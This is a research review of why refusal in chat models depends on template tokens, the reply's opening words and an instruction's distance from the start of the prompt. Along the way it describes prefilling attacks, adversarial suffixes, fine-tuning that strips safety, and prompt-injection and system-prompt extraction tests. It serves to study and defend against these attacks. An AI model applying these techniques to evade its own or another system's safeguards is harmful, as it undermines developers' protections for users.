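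Whether the models intend to refuse and then lose that intention is much less certain. The probe was trained only at the final position, to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning might just mean that the text is about something harmful. The "cliff" would then be where the score begins to reflect the decision rather than where the decision changes.

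Later work somewhat supports that reading. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families. A classifier given a model's internal state at the first token, before any visible reasoning, could predict with about 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would refuse or comply. The outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the reasoning. If this also holds for the models that Yin and colleagues studied, most of those that complied were on course to do so well before the closing tokens.

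A drop in the refusal signal where a model's reasoning begins does not necessarily mean that the model has decided to comply. *First Token Matters* (2026) converted the vectors in each layer at that point into scores for possible next words. In deep layers, "Sorry" and other typical refusal openings fell in rank while words like "Okay" rose, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The pattern seems to reflect the start of a chain of reasoning.

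### Changing the template itself

The most direct test of whether refusal relies on the template is to remove it from an ordinary request, and none of these experiments does that. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) included such a test in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, an earlier study of how to keep chat models safe when developers fine-tune them on harmless data. Before training Llama-2-7B-Chat any further, they tested it with several prompt formats, some with the markers that normally surround a request to Llama 2 and some without.

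On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, attack success with a minimal template was 0.19% whether or not the template included the markers. On DirectHarm4, a harder set of 400 requests, it was 2.75% with the markers and 11.75% without them. Accuracy on grade-school math also fell without the markers, from 20.3% to 15.3%, so the model had become somewhat worse in general. The markers matter, but the model still withheld seriously harmful answers to most requests without them.

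This is the best available evidence against a strong form of anchoring, though it has gaps. A reply counted as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest harm rating, so not all the other replies were refusals. Leong and colleagues also saw only a small average shift of attention toward the template in Llama-2-7B. And even a format without the markers ends in some fixed text, where the model could decide whether to refuse instead. Patching the model in both formats would show whether this happens.

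The main finding of Lyu and colleagues concerns what happens when the template used after fine-tuning differs from the one used during it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on math problems, with or without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to be helpful but safe), then tested each version both with and without the prompt.

| Fine-tuning on math | Safety prompt in use | Attack success on DirectHarm4 | Math accuracy |
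|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| None | Yes | 0.00% | 6.5% |
| Without safety prompt | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| With safety prompt | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| Without safety prompt | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |
| With safety prompt | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after training gave the worst safety result. Training without it and adding it afterward kept attack success at about 1% but slightly lowered math accuracy. Lyu and colleagues recommend this second procedure, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

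GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. After fine-tuning without the safety prompt, attack success was 22.75% without the prompt at test time and 4.50% with it. Much of that difference is the prompt's ordinary effect, since adding it also lowered attack success on the original model from 27.25% to 0.75%. It is fairer to keep the prompt at test time and vary only the training, in which case attack success was 27.00% after fine-tuning with the prompt and 4.50% after fine-tuning without it.

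The loss of safety depends partly on the format used for fine-tuning, but testing in a different format does not always prevent it. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the minimal template and tested it in another format without a safety prompt, attack success rose to 20.50%. Fine-tuning with one safety prompt and testing with a different one also left a noticeable loss of safety.

The result provides little evidence about the template region itself, because the two formats in the table share the same closing markers and differ in the safety prompt, which comes before the request. It does show that what a model learns in fine-tuning can become attached to fixed text in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues do not establish how this happens.

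### Do other decisions gather there too?

If a chat model also determined the length, language and topic of its reply at the template tokens, anchoring would be a general property of chat models rather than an unusual effect of safety training. The natural control is to repeat Leong and colleagues' region-by-region patching on a decision unrelated to harm. No one appears to have published that experiment.

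*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a method that breaks the activations of two models into a shared list of features and shows which ones only one model uses. Of the features specific to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. The chat-specific features include several for kinds of refusal, along with others for jokes, requests for a summary and the reply length the user wants. Minder and colleagues do not say how much of the 40% relates to safety.

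They also ran an intervention on 512 ordinary conversations. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's remaining layers, except at template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own activations. They measured how far the resulting predictions differed from the unaltered chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features they had compared closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of the reply, and keeping the chat model's activations only at the template tokens did at least as well. So a good part of ordinary chat behavior depends on the template tokens, at least in this one small model.

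Probes suggest that some of this predates chat training. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's internal state on the prompt, before it writes anything, predicts the length of its reply, the number of reasoning steps, its answer to a multiple-choice question and its confidence in that answer. Predictions were better for fine-tuned models, but the information was also present in base models. These results are only correlations and do not compare the template with the request.

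Together with the reply that opened with a math problem, this makes it more likely that the template region holds a general summary of the task, including whether it is harmful. Safety training would then have connected refusal to a place where the model already collects what it needs for its reply. Disturbing that place could still make refusal fail, but it could also disrupt other behavior. A direct test would be to patch the template and the request separately and measure the effect on another choice, such as whether the model answers in French or English. If patching the template changed that choice as strongly as it changes refusal, there would be little reason to treat the anchoring of refusal as a peculiarity of safety training.

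## The first words of the reply

The reply begins right after the template region, and much of what safety training changes is in the reply's first few words. Researchers call this shallow alignment, where "shallow" refers to distance into the reply, not to layers of the network.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term and a way to measure it. They took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a public test set, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They then gave each request, with the first $k-1$ tokens of its harmful answer, to a chat model and to the base model behind it, and compared the two predictions for token $k$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

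$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions match. To take invented numbers, if the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the base model gives it 0.1, and both divide the remainder in the same proportions, the divergence is about 1.76.

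For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next word much as their base models did. Some of this decline may have little to do with safety. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the differences between aligned and base models shrank as the text got longer. The divergence doesn't show where in the network the model recognizes harm, and only an intervention can show that the opening words matter.

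### A few words decide the rest

Qi and colleagues wrote the opening of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling, and let the model continue. They first tried this on base models, which had no safety training. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When they prefilled the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had evidently learned how a refusal continues during pretraining, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making those first words likely.

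The reverse also worked. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally answers almost none of these requests, but it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its reply was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was started with the first forty.

Refusal often fails when the opening of the reply changes, even though the request stays the same, which comes close to reliance on an incidental feature. It isn't a clean case, because a half-written answer adds meaning to the input, and coherent text would normally continue it. But bomb instructions are just as dangerous at the sixth token as at the first, so a developer would want the model to refuse however the reply begins.

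Later fine-tuning also does the most damage at the start of the reply. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the loss, its gradient and the resulting change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

### Why training settles on the opening

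Lyu, Cai and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue what it has begun. Supervised training on a refusal sums a loss of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. At each position, the gradient pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$, so a token that is already likely gets only a small push.

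The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Token of the refusal | Probability in the base model | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The first two tokens account for 91% of the loss. If training raises the probability of each to 90% and leaves the other tokens alone, the probability of the whole sentence goes from 0.3% to 48%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model would continue after "Sure, here is", because no training example contains those words.

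Lyu, Cai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training replies a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The sensitivity of its later predictions to a change in the weights is then at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, or about $0.14C$ when $\epsilon = 0.01$, where $C$ limits how strongly the token scores respond to the weights. They show that the later predictions stay close to the base model's through repeated training steps. The result covers both supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO). Including a harmful reply as the rejected one therefore needn't help, since its later tokens are also likely once it has begun.

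The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu, Cai and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions of both refusals and harmful answers, but they describe values of around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. They claim support only for a "soft" version. The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far training can move the model. The argument makes a bias toward the opening plausible, but it doesn't show that the bias must be as strong as the one Qi and colleagues found.

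Other explanations are compatible with this one. Qi and colleagues point to missing data. People don't naturally write examples in which someone starts to explain how to build a bomb and then refuses, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for training to penalize. The preference data may add to the problem, because early tokens often distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one, as Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals*. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions that decide whether a reply is harmful and vanishes after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead emphasizes that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many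 terms of the loss.

### Training past the opening

If the later tokens get too little training signal, one remedy is to create examples where refusing late is both correct and unlikely. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$, with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

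The text switches abruptly from, say, the first step of a bomb recipe to "I cannot fulfill your request". Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 256 such examples, where $k$, the number of harmful tokens before the refusal, was zero half the time and otherwise drawn evenly from 1 to 100. Harmless requests with the model's own original answers were mixed in to preserve its usefulness.

The divergence from the base model became much larger at later tokens, and three kinds of attack became less successful:

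| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-generated suffix (GCG), on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-generated suffix (GCG), on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling result is the least surprising, since the training examples closely resemble that attack. The drops for the other two attacks are better evidence that they worked partly because of shallowness. But the protection weakens as the harmful prefill gets longer. When Lyu, Cai and colleagues trained the same chat model to refuse after 50 harmful tokens, prefilling succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 tokens but 20.9% with 100. Zhang and colleagues,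 by contrast, found that harm becomes easier to detect at a re-inserted assistant header as the reply gets longer.

Other training methods have since produced deeper effects, so a model that writes from left to right can evidently learn more than how to begin a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which orders the preference data as a curriculum, measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the curriculum and 3.3 with standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and answer on safety data, but low divergence on general data.

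The divergence can also move elsewhere. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then commits to a decision. The divergence spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision and faded afterward. Overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe. The decision is still confined to a small part of the text, but it now follows some reasoning about the request.

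### Refusals as a fixed sentence

Refusals of different requests can begin with nearly identical words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". If one sentence is a correct reply to every harmful request, a model can learn to give it without learning anything about what makes a particular request harmful.

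In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn fixed refusals this way. They trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, pairing the harmful ones with one of three kinds of reply: a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated fluent sentence, or a safe reply written for that request. Within about 100 training steps, the models reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly, even on harmful requests they had not trained on. The overlap between the models' output and the request-specific replies stayed much lower.

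Much of this result was bound to happen, because a model can match a constant sentence word for word, while there are many good ways to explain why a particular request is dangerous. The comparison also tracked replies only to harmful requests. A model that says "I cannot help" to those and answers the harmless ones must still tell them apart, perhaps by their meaning, so its decision to refuse depends on the request even though the wording of a fixed refusal may not.

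In a second test, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues compared the gradients that the different replies produce in the output layer alone, starting from the same Llama-3-8B model and the same four harmful requests. The cosine measures how closely each gradient's direction matches that of the gradient for the fixed refusal, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no overlap.

| Reply used in training | Size of gradient | Cosine with the fixed refusal | Loss |
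|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed refusal | 58.6 | 1 | 6.7 |
| An arbitrary string, always the same | 54.4 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| A fixed refusal that gives an explanation | 26.2 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| A reply written for the request | 7.3 | −0.05 | 1.2 |

The fixed refusal and the arbitrary string needed changes of similar size in partly similar directions. But the comparison used only four requests, and the replies differ in length, in how probable they already were under the model, and in how closely they fit the request. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement can't separate the effects of these differences.

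They call a fixed refusal an "outlier" because it is improbable under the original model and nearly the same for every harmful request. Here the word refers to unusual training data, not to massive activations, which are extreme values inside the network that other researchers also call outliers.

Their practical concern is that further training easily removes such refusals. They trained three base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, varying the replies to the harmful ones, and then trained the models further on 10,000 harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful replies on AdvBench before and after the further training.

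| Model | Fixed refusals | Replies explaining the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations were safer at both stages than those trained on fixed refusals, but only Llama's safety dropped much less. Qwen lost about 30 points with explanations and 26 with fixed refusals, and Mistral lost about 60 points either way.

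In the same experiments, recovery examples, which add harmful openings before the fixed refusals, raised the initial share of harmful replies from 49.3% to 64.8% in Qwen and from 41.9% to 77.4% in Llama, though they lowered it in Mistral. Qi and colleagues had started from a chat model that already refused almost everything, which a base model does not do. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the harmful text in these examples can lead to unsafe replies.

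### Protecting a few tokens

Developers often fine-tune a chat model further for a particular task. If refusal depends heavily on a few opening words, keeping those words likely should keep the model safe. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that resists change at chosen positions. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right),$$

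where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two models are identical and $w_t$ is 1. If training has made a token ten times likelier than before, the weight falls to about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

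After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, it was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the constrained model's summaries were nearly as good. The constraint hurt performance more on grade-school math, where it reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Because the constraint was much weaker on later tokens, these results are fairly strong evidence that the opening of the reply matters for how fine-tuning removes refusal.

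Two defenses from 2026 protect particular words instead of positions. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, add a penalty whenever fine-tuning changes the model's score for a word common in refusals:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\left(\ell_{t,k}^{\text{original}}-\ell_{t,k}^{\text{tuned}}\right)^2.$$

Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the score of protected token $k$ at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Protecting only "I" greatly reduced harmful replies. After one version of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 23.7% of the time without the penalty and 2.9% with it. After training on 100 highly harmful examples, the rates were 62.3% and 0.0%.

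Bach and Tran repeated the Alpaca experiment with Llama 2 but protected randomly chosen tokens, and this also made the model safer. They are unsure why but suggest that keeping token-level information from the original model may be enough. The model computes all its token scores from the same final vector, so holding almost any few of these scores fixed at every position probably limits how much that vector can change. If so, the success of protecting "I" is weak evidence that safety is stored in that word.

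*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) seems to give the opposite result. Its method, PACT, protects the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful requests increased most from Qwen's base model to its chat model. They include "I", "cannot" and a comma. Raising these tokens' scores during text generation cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens resulted in 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens increased attack success to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% when random tokens were banned.

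The two controls test different things. In Bach and Tran's control, random tokens restrained training. In the second, they only became more likely in the output, where a random word wouldn't be expected to start a refusal. The researchers also describe the second test as run on Qwen's base model, so it mainly repeats the finding that a base model becomes safe when it starts to sound like a refusal, and it can't establish that the chat model needs those particular words.

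PACT preserved safety well. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on a math dataset containing 10% harmful examples, the attack success rate on HarmBench, another test set, was 94.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.0% with Qi and colleagues' constraint and 29.5% with PACT. Math accuracy was about 81% with PACT, compared with 56% with the earlier constraint.

However, the choice of tokens accounts for little of this. On a news-classification dataset, attack success on HarmBench was 73.0% with the whole vocabulary constrained and 69.0% with only the 50 safety tokens constrained. Weighting the tokens by importance reduced it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the predictions that the model had to match. PACT mixed in predictions from a copy of the original model that was given the assistant header and the reply so far, but not the user's request. Safety also stayed fairly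 stable when PACT protected as many as 1,600 tokens, so the experiments don't show that a small set of words is essential.

### Models that do not write from left to right

In an ordinary chat model, the first word of the reply is also the first word the model generates, so it is hard to tell whether safety depends on the word's position in the text or on when it is generated. Diffusion language models separate the two. They start with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each of many denoising steps, they predict a token for every blank and keep some of those predictions, so they can fill in a word near the end before one near the beginning.

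If shallow alignment came only from writing left to right, it should disappear in diffusion models, which don't have to write in that order. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In the chat versions, typical refusal words appeared most often in the first 8% of denoising steps and in the first 8% of positions in the reply.

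The researchers then inserted a phrase at different places in the blank 128-token reply before denoising began. They gave the base models a refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't help you.") and the chat models an agreement ("Sure, here are the following steps:"). The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model and inserted phrase | None | At 1% of the reply | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
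| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA chat, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream chat, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Agreeing in an early generation step matters even when the agreement is far from the start of the reply. In LLaDA's chat model, an agreement three quarters of the way through still raised unsafe replies from 1.3% to 29.7%. The researchers call this shallow-step alignment. Position in the text also matters a great deal, since an agreement in the second half had little effect in Dream's chat model. The shallowness now involves the early steps as well as, still, the opening of the reply.

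To vary the timing, the researchers waited until a chosen step, then committed "sorry" or "can't" if either was the model's top prediction for any blank. Early commitment made the base models safer, but most of the benefit was gone after step 8. In the chat models, attack success returned to about its usual level by steps 16 to 32. The test always filled the earliest suitable blank, so position could vary along with timing. A word committed early also has more steps in which to influence the others, so timing would probably have some effect in any diffusion model, whatever its safety training.

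Signs of refusal usually appeared even when the final reply was unsafe. In LLaDA's chat model, a refusal word became the top prediction somewhere in the first 16 positions in 98% of unsafe cases, but the model committed to one in only 4.1%. For safe replies, the figures were 100% and 98%. The refusal signal also lasted longer before the model committed to a word in safe replies, averaging about 21 steps compared with 7 in unsafe ones. Committing persistent refusal words early lowered attack success on HarmBench from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, with little effect on math accuracy. These modest gains suggest that some failures occur after the model has begun to favor refusing.

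Diffusion models are an imperfect natural experiment because in practice they may write in nearly the usual order. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found a strong tendency toward sequential generation, which would mean that a token's position in the reply still closely tracks when it was written. They also concluded that the middle tokens of a reply matter more for safety than the first ones, which is hard to reconcile with the insertion experiments. The training data could explain why the opening still matters, since about 97% of LLaDA's safe replies to ordinary harmful requests followed a stock refusal pattern, often starting with "I'm sorry". Training a diffusion model on refusals that come at varied places in the reply would show how much of the effect comes from that pattern.

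## Closeness to the start of the text as a sign of authority

Safety fine-tuning also teaches a model whose instructions to follow. The developer's standing instructions, in the system part of the prompt, should take priority over commands in the text a user supplies. If the developer asks for the verbs in a text and the text reads "Repeat: Access granted", the model should list the verbs rather than obey the command. System text almost always comes first, so a model could learn to obey whatever is closest to the start. *The Illusion of Role Separation* tests this more cleanly than any other study, because one of its experiments changed an instruction's distance from the start without changing a word of the prompt.

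### Training without attacks

A model that resists commands hidden in user text may only have learned what such commands usually look like. The researchers first looked for this in a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned to rank system messages above user messages. The system prompts told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore these limits, which should have no effect if it comes from the user but should arguably lift the limits if it comes from the developer. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. Without this fine-tuning the rates were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking.

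For the main experiment, they wrote training data that contained no attacks. The roughly 2,300 examples were built on 50 system instructions, and each example had a user text that could be read either as data or as a request. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply classifies the question as "Hypothetical" rather than answering it.

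The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on these examples. They then tested the models on attacks from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, in which players try to make a model reveal its instructions or grant access without the password. The fine-tuning examples contained no attacks, so the models could not pass by remembering attacks from this training.

### The type of task as a shortcut

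The fine-tuned Llama resisted many attacks but failed on some that looked easy to resist. In one case the system prompt contained an instruction to check for a password, but the model instead obeyed a user's request to check the grammar of a sentence. Grammar checking resembled the tasks used as system instructions in training.

To test whether the model relied on the type of task, the researchers swapped the system and user text in held-out examples. A model that distinguishes the two roles should then carry out the other instruction. Llama's replies stayed largely the same, so it had been recognizing instructions by what they asked for rather than by the role they appeared in.

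Adding swapped examples to the training data helped a great deal. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama resisted.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

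### Moving an instruction away from the start

After the swap, the type of task no longer showed which text to obey, but that text still came first in every example. The system prompts in training also contained only the task, whereas real ones often open with general remarks. When the researchers put harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, Llama resisted far fewer attacks. Putting the same kind of sentences after the task reduced its resistance much less.

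These sentences have a meaning of their own, which could have distracted the model. The researchers therefore built a simpler diagnostic task. The system prompt asks whether the user's text contains a certain password, to be answered "Yes" or "No", and the user's text tries to make the reply begin with some other word, such as "apple". Comparing the model's scores for these words shows which instruction it is following. They increased the distance between the start of the text and the key instruction in three ways:

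1. They inserted harmless sentences before the instruction.
2. They inserted "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, which add length but almost no meaning.
3. They left the text alone and changed only the position IDs, the numbers from which the model computes its position codes.

Without inserted sentences, accuracy was 100%. The first inserted sentences brought it below 50%, and further ones lowered it gradually. Empty tokens and shifted position IDs also made the model follow the system instruction less as the distance grew. The score of the attack word rose while those of "Yes" and "No" fell, so the model still worked but had begun to follow the wrong instruction.

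The third intervention is the most informative, because these models encode position by rotation. For a pair of vector components that turns by an angle $\theta$ per token, the contribution to the attention score between positions $s$ and $t$ is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi + (t-s)\,\theta\big),$$

where $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the two vectors in those components and $\phi$ is the angle between them before rotation. As *LeRoPE* (2026) explains, only the offset $t-s$ matters, not the absolute positions. Suppose the instruction is at position 20 and the user's text at 40, and both move up by 100. They are still 20 tokens apart, and the only distances that have changed are those to the opening tokens, which stayed where they were. If the researchers shifted the user's text along with the instruction, as they presumably did to avoid overlapping numbers, the model's obedience must have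 depended on attention between the opening tokens and what follows.

This result meets the definition of reliance more fully than the template experiments do, since the wording, order and role markers all stayed the same. It may still overstate how readily ordinary fine-tuning produces the shortcut. The researchers trained only the query and key matrices, which produce the vectors that the rotation applies to. Training could change which tokens the model attended to, but could not directly change what information attention carried or what the MLPs computed, and this may have favored a solution based on position.

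### Why the start might be easy to mark

The researchers conjecture that pretrained models are very good at marking the first tokens, possibly because of attention sinks, and worse at using role delimiters, which are rare in pretraining data. They did not test whether sinks play any part. They also tried training the delimiters' vectors, which helped only slightly.

Two findings give reason to doubt the second half of the conjecture. Gemma 2 has no system role, so the researchers had to add one to its template. If unfamiliar delimiters were the main problem, Gemma should have done worse than Llama, but after the same fine-tuning on the original examples it did better on all four tests. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the special tokens marking roles carry a lot of authority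 in three of four model families, and that instruction tuning strengthens a model's preference for them. Delimiters can evidently become strong signals, even if the small training set in the role-separation study did not make them so.

### Putting a gap between the roles

The repair that the researchers propose is position-enhanced fine-tuning, or PFT. It makes the system and user parts look farther apart by leaving a gap in the position IDs. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token gets

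$$k + 1 + d$$

instead of $k+1$. Within each part the tokens keep their order and spacing. The researchers tried gaps between 64 and 1,024 and chose by validation loss, which favored $d=512$ for Llama and $d=256$ for Gemma.

In their sample prompt, the system instruction "Extract" is at position 4 and the user's word "Translate" is at position 12. A gap of 512 moves "Translate" to position 524, which increases the distance between the two words from 8 tokens to 520. For a pair of components that rotates by 0.01 radians per token, the difference in rotation between the two words grows from about 5 degrees to about 298. The distance from the start of the user's header to "Translate" stays at 3 tokens.

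The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on the original examples, fine-tuning that also trains the delimiters, and PFT. The figures are again the share of attacks resisted.

| Model | Test | Ordinary | Delimiters trained | PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gandalf, summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama | Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama | Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
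| Llama | Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma | Gandalf, summarization | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma | Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | Tensor Trust, extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma | Tensor Trust, hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The one loss, from 90% to 85% on Llama, is about six of 114 prompts and could easily be chance. The gain on extraction, from 33% to 62%, is around 145 of 500 prompts and is surely real. But adding swapped examples to the data, with no change to position IDs, had improved extraction more than the gap did, from 33% to 96%. It had also raised hijacking from 33% to 72%.

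The gap was more useful against the begin-of-text shortcut. After training on the data with swapped examples, models with a gap of either size resisted more attacks than the alternatives when general sentences came before the task. The alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning on extra examples that contained such sentences. The researchers say the improvement came with no loss of performance, which is nearly right. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 98% without a gap, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with one of 512, while Gemma's stayed at 100%.

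It isn't clear which rule the models learned from the gap. They may have learned that a large jump in position separates developer from user, which would hold for a prompt of any length. Or they may have learned that anything more than about 512 positions from the start belongs to the user, which is the old shortcut with a later cutoff. Unless the inserted sentences took up more positions than the gap, a model using either rule would pass these tests. A 2,000-token system prompt with its key instruction at the end would distinguish the two, because a model using the second rule would treat that instruction as user text.

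*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) objects more generally that position codes mark where a token is, not whether its source is trusted. PFT partly answers this, because the developer's software sets the gap according to the role and users can't create one by typing. Still, nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the text beyond the gap as data. Other researchers mark each token's role directly, with role embeddings or rotated embeddings.

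### Newer models and other positions

An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports the idea that models represent early text as system text. The researchers trained probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to recognize which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training data put identical passages inside each role's tags at the same positions, so the probes could not learn to associate the system role with the start. The researchers then removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100.

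The probes gave untagged text at the very start a probability of nearly 100% of being system text, and this fell almost steadily with position. The real system message, at token 100, got only about 5%. Ye and colleagues say that this validates the earlier hypothesis, but a probe can't show that the model acts on what it represents. They also found that the ratio of system to user probability helped predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. The AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from token count and 0.5 for chance. This result is a correlation, and they ran the position test on one model.

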